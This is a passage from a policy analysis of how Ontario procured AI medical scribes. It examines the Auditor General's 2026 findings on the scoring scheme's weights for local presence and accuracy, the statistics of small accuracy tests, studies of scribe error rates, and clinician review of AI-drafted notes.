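Most of these legal difficulties disappear at the second-stage purchase, because the test is then a requirement on the product the buyer is choosing, which all three regimes permit. Under an EU framework, the original documents must still have mentioned the possibility of a test, since a buyer can't introduce wholly new terms when it places an order.

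The question of equivalent evidence is also simpler if the buyer runs the test itself. A buyer that demands a certificate may have to accept one from another laboratory that used easier recordings, and then has to argue about whether the two certificates are comparable. It avoids that argument by running the same recordings through every bidder's product as part of the evaluation, because it is then only comparing bids.

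Testing at the second stage would take much more of clinicians' time. Testing 30 products once, at admission, would take 1,500 hours, while 100 hospitals each testing four products at the second stage would need 20,000. In practice few hospitals would run the tests. Ontario's family doctors are an extreme case. Most run private practices that procurement law doesn't cover, so they could legally demand any test they liked, but they have no means of carrying one out.

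An agency could get around much of this by admitting companies on ordinary supplier conditions, testing their products once, and letting each buyer use the results as a product requirement. Suppliers without a result could offer equivalent proof. Testing would cost no more than it would as a condition of admission, and the agency wouldn't have to stretch the meaning of "technical ability".

For a small firm, the burden of testing depends mainly on who pays. Running 300 recordings through a finished product is cheap, but hiring an outside laboratory may not be. An EU buyer can't charge suppliers for joining a dynamic purchasing system, and a British authority can charge only those that win contracts, as a percentage of the contract's value. An agency that runs its own test at admission must therefore fund it. If it requires a laboratory certificate instead, the supplier pays, and a company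 with 20 clinics as customers would have a much stronger case than one with a thousand that the condition is disproportionate.

### When a buyer may favour local suppliers

The WTO agreement requires each party to treat suppliers from the others no less favourably than its own. It also bans offsets, meaning conditions that encourage local development, such as domestic content or local investment. Buyers may not "take account of" an offset, so they may neither require one nor award points for it. They must also count a supplier's work abroad when judging its abilities.

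These duties apply only to the purchases and suppliers the agreement covers. A government may favour local firms in purchases below the set values or in sectors left out of its annexes, and it may treat suppliers from countries outside the agreement less well. In *Kolin* (2024), which concerned a Turkish company bidding for railway work in Croatia, the EU's Court of Justice held that firms from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU can't claim equal treatment. The proposed EU regulation would build on this by letting buyers exclude such firms or give European bids a scoring advantage. The Commission's draft *Explanatory Memorandum* describes these preferences as fully compatible with the WTO agreement.

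Ontario has its own preference law, the Building Ontario Businesses Initiative Act, 2022, whose detailed rules took effect in 2024. Public bodies must favour Ontario businesses in purchases below thresholds set at about the level where trade agreements begin to apply. A company qualifies if it has its headquarters or main office in the province, or at least 250 full-time employees there. For larger purchases, the Canadian Free Trade Agreement generally stops a province from favouring its own suppliers, although it allows a preference of up to 10 percent for value added in Canada.

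Ontario awarded points to bidders for its scribe list if they had a presence in the province. Those points would need a justification under the trade agreements if the agreements cover this kind of service and the arrangement's estimated value is above the Act's limits. A province-wide arrangement could easily be worth that much, and a preference for firms with an Ontario address would be hard to defend if the agreements apply.

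A buyer can turn some of its reasons for wanting a local supplier into product requirements. If it is worried about privacy, it can require the company to keep recordings on Canadian servers. If it is worried about support, it can require a reply within an hour while clinics are open. Foreign companies could meet both requirements, and both, unlike the company's address, would affect how well the product serves patients.

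## How Ontario scored AI medical scribes

Ontario was legally free to test scribes before approving them. Shelley Spence, the Auditor General of Ontario, published the scoring scheme in her special report of 12 May 2026, so the public can see how the province used that freedom. The report covers AI across the provincial government, including staff use of chatbots and a facial-recognition service for checking identities, but five of its ten recommendations concern scribes.

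Spence's staff did their fieldwork from January to November 2025. They interviewed officials and read the request for bids, the suppliers' bids and the evaluators' assessments. They did not run the scribes themselves, and the errors they reported came from the evaluators' comments. The report is therefore good evidence of how the province chose its suppliers but much weaker evidence of how well the products work now.

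### From 20 suppliers to 29

Supply Ontario designed the request for bids in consultation with OntarioMD, the Ministry of Health and Ontario Health, the agency that coordinates the province's health services. The criteria that doctors helped to develop also drew on input from the Ontario Medical Association, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology. But the Auditor General attributes the scoring approach, which determined how many points each criterion earned, to Supply Ontario.

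In the qualification stage, suppliers attested that they met requirements such as security controls and comprehensive notes. Those that attested to all of them moved on to the scoring stage, where evaluators awarded up to 530 points across 51 requirements. A supplier needed 371 points for approval.

Twenty suppliers qualified, and the arrangement took effect on 27 April 2025. On 15 January 2026, Supply Ontario (2026) invited more applications, but only from companies not yet on the list, so the original suppliers kept their places without competing again. It mentioned no change to the scoring in that invitation. Spence's fieldwork had ended before this second intake opened, so her findings cover only the original 20 suppliers, not the newer ones among the 29 on Supply Ontario's page in July.

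### The 530 points

The Auditor General of Ontario published the maximum points for each criterion and the average score of the 20 approved suppliers. The percentages below are calculated from those figures.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score | Average as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30.0% | 136 | 86% |
| Data privacy and legal controls, apart from bias | 120 | 22.6% | 83 | 69% |
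| Bias controls | 10 | 1.9% | 6 | 60% |
| System security controls, apart from the next two rows | 63 | 11.9% | 45 | 71% |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 1.9% | 3 | 30% |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | 20 | 3.8% | 7 | 35% |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10.0% | 47 | 89% |
| Clinical format | 47 | 8.9% | 43 | 91% |
| Business, including interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5.3% | 23 | 82% |
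| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 3.8% | 12 | 60% |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 | 76% |

An appendix to the same report groups some of these points differently. It puts bias controls under privacy and legal controls, for a total of 130 points, and puts the assessments and the SOC 2 report under security, for a total of 93. Both versions add up to 530, but taking 63 as the whole security score underestimates it by about a third.

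The fairness of Spence's criticism depends partly on how the criteria are grouped. She objected that Supply Ontario gave low weights to security, accuracy and bias. For security, she cited the 2 percent for assessments and the 4 percent for audit reports. But security as a whole carried 17.5 percent, and security and privacy together carried 223 points, or 42 percent, so it is hard to say that Supply Ontario neglected them. Her criticism is much stronger on accuracy, which was worth at most 20 points, and on bias, which was worth at most 10.

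The clinical format criterion partly covered accuracy, since it included whether the supplier monitors and improves its notes over time, but it mostly covered things such as templates, customisation and languages. Evaluators looked at notes only for the 20-point criterion, and each supplier had produced those notes from two simulated recordings.

Seven requirements about a supplier's presence in Ontario were worth 159 points in total, compared with 151 for accuracy, bias, business and all of security combined. On average, each of the seven was worth nearly 23 points, more than the entire accuracy criterion.

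Accepting the standard contract was a single requirement worth 53 points, and a supplier lost points for each change it requested. Supply Ontario sensibly wanted uniform terms, because negotiating separately with every supplier is slow and a clinic can more easily rely on a contract that is the same for everyone. But a company could earn more points by signing without amendments than by submitting perfect notes, perfect bias controls and a SOC 2 report combined.

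### What the total pass mark let through

Supply Ontario set no minimum score on any criterion in the scoring stage, so vendors could make up for points lost on one criterion with points earned on another. A vendor could lose as many points as the gap between the pass mark and the maximum and still pass.

A supplier that scored zero for all of security, for accuracy and for bias would lose 93, 20 and 10 points respectively. It would still have 407 points, 36 more than it needs to pass. If it also lost all 28 business points, it would pass with 379.

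Let T be the total points available, P the pass mark and m the maximum for one criterion. A supplier that scores zero on that criterion and full marks on all the others gets T − m points, so it fails only if m is greater than T − P. In Ontario, T − P was 530 − 371 = 159 points, or 30 percent of the total. No criterion was worth more than that, so a supplier could score zero on any one of them and still pass.

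Presence in Ontario was worth 159 points. Without them, a supplier could reach 371 points only with full marks on all 44 other requirements, including an unamended contract and perfect notes. All 20 approved suppliers produced notes with errors, so a company with no connection to Ontario had almost no chance. Whether or not Supply Ontario intended this, no other requirement in the scoring stage came as close to being compulsory.

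Few real bidders would score zero on some criteria and full marks on others, so the average approved supplier, which scored 405 points, is a more realistic example. Without its 12 points for accuracy, it would have 393 and still pass. If it also lost its points for bias, the threat and privacy assessments and the SOC 2 report, it would have 377 and still pass. If it lost only its 55 security points, it would have 350 and fail. Security as a whole could therefore decide the outcome for an ordinary supplier, but accuracy could not. Some suppliers closer to the pass mark may have needed every point they earned for their notes.

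### Points for being in Ontario

Approval was easier for a local company. A supplier with all 159 points for presence in the province needed 212 of the other 371 points, or 57 percent, to get onto the list. The average approved supplier earned 269 of those other points, so it needed at least 102 points for presence.

Ontario scored local presence and note quality on the same scale, so a vendor's Toronto head office could make up for its scribe naming the wrong drug. There is a case for using public purchasing to build up local firms. At the C.D. Howe Institute meeting on health AI, Gavin Tong of the consultancy Accenture argued that Canadian health care is reluctant to be the first customer for new technology, so companies often launch abroad. Another participant wanted health purchasing to serve domestic economic goals, as Canada's shipbuilding strategy does. A province can pursue that aim,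 within its trade agreements, without letting it offset poor notes.

Heidi Health, the Australian company that later won the contract for general practices across the English Midlands, was missing from Ontario's first list. In an open letter to Canadian clinicians, it called its exclusion "truly surprising". Canadian Healthcare Network's *AI scribe colossus from Down Under gains foothold in Canada* (2026) reported that the company claimed a 60 percent market share in the United Kingdom and was one of six suppliers recommended by British Columbia's health authority. Heidi Health may have been left off because of its location, or because it lost points on its notes or contract terms. Spence published only averages, so the reason is unclear. The company was on the list by July 2026.

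The criterion also covered local partnerships and experience in the province, so a company could earn points without being based there. In *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website*, Giancola and Vescera investigated one of the original 20 products, ADGScribe, whose parent company has a registered office in the Vancouver area. Its website carried testimonials from two doctors whom the reporters could not find in any Canadian register, and listed an invalid phone number. The company did not answer their questions. A supplier with no points for presence needed full marks everywhere else, so ADGScribe almost certainly earned some presence points. The criterion was a poor guide to whether a clinic could reach the supplier when something went wrong.

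### Recommendation 5 and Supply Ontario's reply

Spence's fifth recommendation was that Supply Ontario, in future purchases of AI, give more weight to security and privacy controls, bias and accuracy, and set a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the added weight but accepted the minimum scores. This was the only disagreement that any government body recorded with the report's ten recommendations.

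Supply Ontario defended the scoring by saying that the "combined weight between mandatory criteria and technical criteria" was appropriate. This is a good argument in principle, because a supplier that fails a mandatory requirement is out, however many points it would have scored. If a scribe must produce a full and accurate note just to enter the competition, 20 further points for doing so especially well may be enough.

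The argument depends on someone checking the mandatory requirements, but in Ontario the suppliers attested to their own compliance. All 20 approved suppliers had attested that their products generated comprehensive notes. In the scoring stage, products from 17 of them left out key details of a patient's mental health in at least one of the two test notes, yet all 17 remained approved. The qualification stage may have excluded companies that admitted a gap, but it did not stop companies that were wrong about their own products. Supply Ontario has a stronger case on security and privacy, which also counted for a substantial share of the points.

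Spence's case for higher weights has a different problem. Suppose Supply Ontario had raised accuracy from 4 percent of the total to 15 percent, or about 80 points. That is far below the 159 points a supplier could lose and still pass, so a zero for the accuracy of its notes would not by itself exclude a supplier. If the other criteria shrank in proportion, the average approved supplier would need about 30 percent of the accuracy points to pass, when it actually needed none. But a supplier that earned more than about 82 percent of the other points would still need none.

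Scoring weights matter more in a competition with one winner, where a few points can change who gets the contract. On a prequalification list, a supplier with 371 points has the same status as one with 530, so the weights matter only for suppliers near the pass mark.

A minimum score applies to every supplier. One that scores below the minimum for accuracy fails, however good its security is and wherever its head office is. Supply Ontario therefore accepted the more useful half of the recommendation, although its usefulness depends on two things that Supply Ontario left undecided.

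The effect of a minimum score for accuracy would depend on where it was set. A minimum of 14 out of 20 would match the 70 percent that Supply Ontario required overall. The approved suppliers averaged 12, so at least one of them would have failed, and probably several. A minimum of 2 might have excluded nobody. If suppliers had been required to produce two notes without errors, none would have qualified. Setting a minimum means deciding how many mistakes are acceptable and of what kind, which Ontario could avoid by using a total pass mark. It would also require a more thorough test, since two recordings are weak grounds for excluding a company.

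The other question is which criteria will have minimum scores. Spence asked for them on security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Supply Ontario agreed, but said the thresholds would "ensure security and privacy controls are emphasized" and did not mention accuracy or bias. A future competition with a minimum score for security alone would fit that explanation, but would leave the weakest part of the scribe scheme unchanged.

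### Objections to the audit

The minister responsible for procurement, Stephen Crawford, disputed the audit on the day it came out. CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments 'hallucinated' in testing* (2026) quotes him stressing that doctors make the final decisions on prescriptions. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, he said the errors arose only in testing. Evaluators did see the errors in testing, but the same 20 suppliers then went onto the list for doctors to use. A spokesperson for the health minister told Giancola and Vescera that about 5,000 Ontario physicians were using a scribe and that there were no known reports of patient harm.

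Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian health care, objected that the audit judged a 2024 procurement rather than the scribes doctors use now. In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), he called the programme a rare case of government leadership and said that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, similarly told Glauser, in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), that 2024 models were much less accurate than today's.

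Falk and Li are right that the error counts shouldn't be used to judge current products, but their objection doesn't apply to the scoring. An average supplier could score zero for accuracy and still pass, which makes the scheme a weak check on bad notes in any year. If the listed scribes have improved since 2024, little of that improvement is due to the scoring.

The best argument for giving accuracy few points is that clinicians review the notes, so evaluators might reasonably give the points to things doctors can't check for themselves. Glauser interviewed Nihal Haque, a Toronto geriatrician whose scribe wrote that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink at all. He corrected the error immediately. But he always reviews his notes, so his experience is little evidence of how many errors a hurried colleague would miss. The argument also supports moving points from accuracy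 to security, but not giving 159 points to presence in Ontario.

France Gélinas, the health critic for the opposition New Democrats, wants the province to make every approved supplier reapply. Supply Ontario has not promised to do this. Its commitment on minimum scores covers only future AI purchases, so the original 20 suppliers can stay on the list without ever meeting a minimum score. Spence's office normally follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five. The first follow-up is due in 2028, the year the list's original term expires.

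An earlier sign may come from Ontario's much larger purchase of a shared electronic medical record for primary care. The consultancy Santis Health describes a competition for a handful of province-wide systems, with documents that show the government's current thinking on AI. Raza and Spithoff argued in Healthy Debate that the province should apply the lessons of the scribe list before that procurement began. If it has, any AI features in those systems will have to meet minimum scores for both accuracy and security.

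## How much accuracy tests in a tender can show

Ontario awarded its 20 points for accurate notes based on one test with two recordings. If Supply Ontario sets a minimum score for accuracy in its next AI purchase, a similar test could decide whether a supplier makes the list. The test was enough to reveal problems in the scribes as a group, but it could not have shown that any single product was safe.

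### Ontario's two recordings

Supply Ontario gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings of a clinician talking with a patient. Each supplier ran them through its scribe offline and sent in the notes, with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was an accurate and complete summary.

The Auditor General of Ontario went through the evaluators' comments on the 20 approved suppliers and found three kinds of error:

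- Nine suppliers' scribes made things up. Some notes included a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Others stated "no masses found", or that the patient was anxious, when the conversation had covered neither.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of those did so in both.

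These figures count suppliers, so "twelve of 20" doesn't mean that a scribe gets the drug wrong in 60 percent of its notes. The 20 suppliers handed in 40 notes, of which between 12 and 24 had the wrong drug. For mental health, 11 suppliers missed details in one note and six in both, which makes 23 notes out of 40. The C.D. Howe Institute, summarising the Auditor General's presentation, put omissions at 30 percent, which is the share of suppliers that missed details in both notes. The share that missed details in at least one is 85 percent.

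All 40 notes also describe the same two conversations. If one doctor prescribed a drug with an easily confused name, many scribes may have misheard that one word but might do better with other patients. The evaluators could not check this without more conversations.

### What two notes can prove

If an AI scribe makes a serious error in 10 percent of its notes, evaluators who check two notes have an 81 percent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of finding no serious errors.

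The same calculation can also put an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance of two clean notes is (1 − p)², which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 78 percent. Evaluators who see two clean notes can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the scribe gets fewer than about 78 percent of its notes wrong.

If a test of n notes finds no errors, the highest error rate it can't rule out at 95% confidence is the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ equals 0.05. For larger tests, p is close to 3 divided by n. The table gives some examples, with the separate chances that a poor scribe and a good one would pass a test that allows no errors.

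| Notes tested, all clean | Highest error rate still open (95% confidence) | Chance of passing with errors in 10% of notes | Chance of passing with errors in 1% of notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 81% | 98% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% | 90% |
| 29 | 10% | 5% | 75% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | Practically none | 5% |

If no errors were allowed, a scribe with serious errors in 1 percent of its notes would fail a test of 299 notes 95 percent of the time, as the last column shows. A large test that allows a few errors is better. For example, a test could fail any scribe with more than three wrong-drug notes in 300. A scribe that makes this mistake in 0.5 percent of its notes would pass 93 percent of the time, and one that makes it in 3 percent would pass 2 percent of the time. A buyer could be 95 percent confident that a scribe that passed had a wrong-drug error rate below about 2.6 percent.

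Failures are more informative than passes. A scribe that named the wrong drug in 1 percent of its notes would have about a 2 percent chance of doing so at least once in two notes. Among 20 scribes with that error rate, most likely none would make this mistake, but in Ontario 12 did. The test therefore showed that the scribes as a group handled these conversations badly.

The test could not rank the scribes, though. One bad note out of two is compatible with any error rate from about 1 percent to 99 percent. If both recordings included a prescription and all 20 scribes had the same 37 percent chance of getting the drug wrong in any note, about eight would have got both notes right by luck, which is how many did. The results therefore don't show that those eight were better than the other twelve.

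### Private attempts and live demonstrations

An AI scribe can produce a different note each time it processes the same recording, because its language models usually choose words with some randomness. A supplier working offline could run a recording several times and submit the best note. If each attempt has a 25 percent chance of being clean, the chance that at least one of five is clean is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 percent. For two recordings, the chance of submitting two clean notes rises from 6 percent with one attempt at each to 58 percent with five.

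Suppliers in Ontario attested that their notes were unedited, but a supplier that generated five notes and submitted the best one unedited could have signed truthfully. The Auditor General raised the risk of repeated runs and of altered notes, but did not report that any supplier had done either. If some suppliers did pick their best notes, their scribes were worse than those notes suggested, because picking the best note can only improve the result.

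The audit's ninth recommendation was that Supply Ontario make live demonstrations mandatory in future AI purchases. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to "consider" using them. Live demonstrations would be worth having because, when the evaluators play the recording themselves and score the first note that appears, a supplier can't choose which note to submit or edit it.

However, two recordings prove little about a good product, whether they are played in a live demonstration or sent by email. Playing 300 recordings of ten minutes each would take 50 hours per product, because a listening scribe takes in audio at the speed of speech, though several devices could run side by side unattended. The evaluators would need the ordinary version of the product, on an ordinary device, and recordings that the supplier had never heard.

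### What counts as an error

The arithmetic so far assumes that everyone agrees on what a serious error is. Ontario's published test results don't grade errors by severity, so a missing mental health detail might be a passing remark about stress or a mention of suicidal thoughts.

Researchers have measured the errors of AI scribes in several ways since 2025. For *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), medical residents read scripts of real visits, edited for clarity, to two commercial scribes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to rate drafts from their own clinics. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) put the same consultations through three commercial scribes and used AI models to search the notes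 for errors. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington led a comparison of scribes with human note-takers for the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans. UW Medicine summarises it in *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026).

| Study | Material | Who judged the notes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 2 scribes, 44 notes from 11 scripts | The residents who had read the scripts; reviewers then sorted the errors by type | Errors in 70% of notes, 2.9 per note on average |
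| Taylor and colleagues | 1 scribe, 356 notes from real visits in July and August 2024 | The doctor who had seen the patient | Omissions in 18% of notes, fabrications in 11.5%, an error posing serious risk in 5.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | 3 scribes, 565 notes from 142 recorded or scripted consultations | AI reviewers, with two clinicians checking samples | At least one confirmed error in 31.3% of notes |
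| UW Medicine | 11 scribes and 18 clinicians, notes on the same 5 recorded visits | 30 raters who did not know who had written each note | Clinicians' notes scored higher in all 5 visits |

The gap between 70 percent and 5.3 percent is partly due to how severe an error had to be to count. Biro's team counted every error, including a note that failed to say which ear the doctor had examined. The doctors at Davis scored each error from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for potentially serious and imminent harm. Irrelevant detail about a patient's computer skills rated a 1. A false statement that the patient had diabetes rated a 4, and a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, rated a 5. The 5.3 percent includes only errors that scored 4 or 5. A scribe with that rate would still produce two notes without a serious error in either 90 percent of the time.

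Severity scores are hard to compare across tests because people apply them differently. Taylor Anderson, a physician at Oregon Health & Science University, led a 2025 test of five scribes that found an average of 3.0 errors per case with the potential for moderate to severe harm, according to Federal Practitioner. The doctors at Davis scored only 59 errors in 356 notes at 3 or more, or 0.17 per note. The products and patients differed, but probably not enough to explain an eighteenfold gap. The Davis doctors rated their own visits, typically about four hours later, and could report an omission only if they remembered what was missing, so they probably undercounted omissions.

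Fox and colleagues measured how much the measured error rate depends on the reviewer. An AI model proposed thousands of possible errors, and reviewing models accepted or rejected each one. In a sample of 115 notes, reviewers told to reject anything they could defensibly reject confirmed at least one error in 28 percent of the notes. One of the same models, told to apply the standard of an informal read before signing, confirmed at least one in 97 percent of them. A model from another developer, given the strict instructions, did so in 55 percent. Two clinicians who checked samples of the work upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw. They also judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine, which suggests that the strict count is too low.

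An error rate in a tender is useful only alongside the rules used to count the errors. An agency that sets a maximum of 5 percent without saying how evaluators will count has not really set a standard. It needs to define a serious error, with examples, before the competition opens, and have the same people apply that definition to every bidder. It also has to say what the percentage is a percentage of. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test of a scribe that used video as well as sound to record patients' medication histories. Only 2 percent of 2,160 data points were wrong, but the 46 errors included eight wrong drug names and a prawn allergy recorded as no allergy.

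AI reviewers could save clinicians much of the time that large tests take, and the model calls for all 565 notes cost Fox's team about $530. But in a companion study, the team found that AI judges were good at noticing content a scribe had added or altered and little better than chance at noticing omissions. Clinicians would still have to look for omissions, which made up more than half of the errors that Biro's team found in each product.

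To decide what error rate to accept, an agency also needs to know how good doctors' own notes are. In Reddy's study the clinicians' notes were better in every case, but the clinicians were writing for a test, without other patients waiting. A small outpatient trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, compared 18 pairs of AI and clinician notes, each pair covering the same appointment. The AI notes scored slightly higher overall, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6, because they were more thorough and better organised, but they scored slightly lower on accuracy. Ontario's evaluators had no clinician-written notes on the two recordings to compare with the AI notes.

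### Whether the results are out of date

Will Falk, the consultant who objected that the audit described an old generation of scribes, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that newer systems were better. He is very likely right, given how much the underlying models have improved since 2024, but it is unclear whether newer scribes still make the errors that worried the evaluators.

Fox's team collected its notes in June and August 2026 and found the same kinds of mistake. One scribe replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Another halved a prescribed dose of paracetamol. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Falk himself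 said that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate.

The error rates in these studies don't show how much scribes have improved, because the studies used different recordings, reviewers and definitions. To measure progress, an agency would have to run the same unpublished recordings through each new version and score the notes by the same rules, which it could do when it re-tests products after updates. Falk's objection also counts against the list he defends. If two years is long enough to make test results irrelevant, the original suppliers hold their places until 2028 on results that no longer apply to their products.

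### Accents, noise and the choice of recordings

Fifty-nine clean notes rule out a 5 percent error rate only if the recordings resemble the consultations where the scribe will be used. Fifty-nine recordings of the same doctor in a quiet office would show only that the scribe works for that doctor in that office.

Test conditions make a large difference. In Reddy's comparison, two of the five visits had speakers with non-English accents, one had background noise and one had both patient and clinician in masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The gap between clinicians and AI scribes was widest in the noisy visit, about low back pain, where clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' 20.3, according to epocrates. In a visit about chest pain, the scores were 42.2 and 34.8. Because only one visit had background noise, the study can't separate the effect of noise from that of back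 pain, but a buyer would want to know about a gap like that before signing.

Scripted conversations may also be too easy. Fox and colleagues found confirmed errors in 43 percent of notes from recordings of real British clinicians with actors as patients. For scenarios the team wrote itself, they found confirmed errors in 18 percent of notes when the scenario included deliberate traps and 14 percent when it did not. The medical content may explain part of the difference, but a tender that relies on a few tidy scripts is likely to make every bidder look more accurate than it is. Ontario's test was also a simulation, and its scribes still did badly.

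The most useful recordings would include situations in which a scribe is likely to fill a gap with invented details. Two of the three scribes that Fox's team tested reported physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place. Two recorded that a clinician had applied a thumb splint, when the clinician had suggested it and then immediately decided against it. The test should also include consultations through an interpreter. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, two scribes carried 11 and 12 of an interpreter's 20 mistakes into the notes. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe repeated eight and the other all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language would struggle to catch these.

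#### Testing for each group of patients

A scribe with a good average accuracy score can still work badly for some patients. The Auditor General gave the example of a scribe that misinterprets health details because a patient or clinician has an accent. Ontario asked suppliers to describe how they control bias, but did not ask for test results. Supply Ontario has since agreed to require bias test results from suppliers in future AI purchases.

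Measuring error rates by accent takes far more recordings than measuring an overall rate. If 30 of 300 recordings feature speakers with a particular accent and all 30 notes are clean, the error rate for those speakers could still be as high as 9.5 percent. Ruling out an error rate of 5 percent takes 59 clean notes per group, or 354 for six groups. Comparing groups takes even more. If a scribe made serious errors in 5 percent of notes for one group and 10 percent for another, a tester would need about 435 notes from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. An agency is unlikely to do that for every accent in Ontario, but it could pick the few groups that seem most at risk and set a maximum error rate for each.

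#### The identity check

Ontario had the same problem with a non-medical system. Its Document Verification Service will let people prove who they are online, by matching their face in a live video, before they use government services, which may later include social assistance. The supplier gave the ministry two reports on its tests of the system. The first, from November 2022, covered 214 people, a group the report described as "too small" and not diverse enough to represent Canadians. The second, from February 2023, tested whether the system could detect an impostor, such as someone holding up a photograph. It covered only people aged 18 to 30 and 51 to 70.

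If the system had recognised all 214 people in the sample, the ministry could have been 95 percent confident that it fails for fewer than 1.4 percent of people like them. But suppose 11 of the 214 came from one ethnic group. Even if the system had recognised all 11, its failure rate for that group could have been as high as 24 percent. The ministry did not challenge the gaps in the reports, and by November 2025 it had no plan for more representative testing.

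The audit's fourth recommendation was for the ministry to check that suppliers' test samples are large enough and represent Ontario's population. The ministry agreed, and says it has since begun a phased launch with more diverse users and kept other ways to prove identity, such as doing so in person. The Auditor General has not yet verified this. The in-person option is a safeguard because people know when the system has rejected them and can use it instead. A patient whose accent causes errors in an AI scribe's note may not know about them, because the patient may never see the note.

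### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Falk and the minister, Stephen Crawford, both responded to the audit by saying that doctors are the safeguard. If doctors reliably caught the errors, a weak test in the tender would matter much less.

Governments rely heavily on the assumption that clinicians will catch an AI scribe's errors. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an October 2026 analysis of official documents on scribes, found that guidance written specifically for AI scribes agrees most clearly on the clinician's duty to check the note, though the documents differ on what the check should detect. Researchers have barely tested whether this check works. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that no current research examines the edited note that goes into the patient's chart. *From authoring to editing*, on training doctors to use scribes, describes the same lack of research on whether reviewers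 are competent at the task and whether they review the notes at all.

The best evidence in the minister's favour comes from older dictation software. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other health care, reports that the share of notes with significant errors fell from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent after professional transcriptionists corrected them, before the doctors signed them. This shows that people can fix most of a machine's mistakes, but the appeal of an AI scribe is that nobody has to do that work.

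The evidence on AI is less comforting. Clinicians in the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* said they checked an average of 70 percent of what AI drafted for them, although most had seen such tools make clinically relevant errors. Those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some of them may sensibly have concentrated on the risky passages, but the survey data can't distinguish this from carelessness. At Davis, doctors changed nothing in 15 percent of the 960 drafts for which the scribe's supplier provided editing data. These drafts may have needed no changes, however, since doctors found no fault in 68 percent of the notes they rated.

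Wrong suggestions from an AI system can badly mislead the people reviewing them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, by Dratsch and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Checking a note is a different task, and a family doctor who has just prescribed a drug should notice the wrong name more easily than a radiologist notices a wrong classification. But the radiologists had the image in front of them, whereas a doctor looking for a missing detail has only memory to go on. Biro and colleagues suggest that this may make omissions the hardest errors to find, especially for doctors who review their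 notes after seeing several patients.

The scribe's own error rate would matter even if clinicians reviewed its drafts very well. Infoway's programme covers about 1.2 million patient encounters a month, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. If 5.3 percent of the drafts contained a serious error, as at Davis, there would be about 64,000 such drafts a month. If clinicians caught 90 percent of them, about 6,400 would still enter patients' records. The Davis figure comes from one American hospital system in 2024, so these totals are only a guide to scale. Whatever share clinicians caught, a scribe with half the error rate would halve the number that got through.

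Ontario did not require AI scribes to record that a clinician had reviewed each note. The audit recommended (recommendation 6) that Supply Ontario require suppliers to add a sign-off feature, so that clinicians must confirm their review. Supply Ontario agreed, but promised only to work with suppliers on whether this would be feasible in future scribe purchases.

A sign-off would record who approved the note, which helps after something goes wrong. A single button at the end of a long clinic would do little to catch errors, since people soon learn to click through it. A better design would ask the clinician to confirm the few items where mistakes are most dangerous, such as drugs and doses, allergies, and any examination the note describes. An agency could test this safeguard, on which the minister's answer depends, by giving clinicians draft notes with planted errors and counting how many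 they catch with each design.

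## What suppliers report about their own products

Ontario's evaluators saw notes from the two test recordings, but they relied mostly on suppliers for information about security, privacy and bias. Buyers who use England's registry or Canada's federal list rely on suppliers for information about accuracy as well, so it matters how much suppliers choose to disclose.

### The AI FactSheet

The best evidence on what suppliers report comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments formed in 2023. It publishes the AI FactSheet, a form that agencies send to AI suppliers. Suppliers use blank text boxes to answer 23 open-ended questions on matters such as the system's purpose, training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies use the form. The coalition keeps suppliers' forms in a searchable public register. Like the hub that runs NHS England's registry, it mainly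 checks that the forms are complete.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 forms that suppliers had completed by October 2025. Two researchers scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information), using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies.

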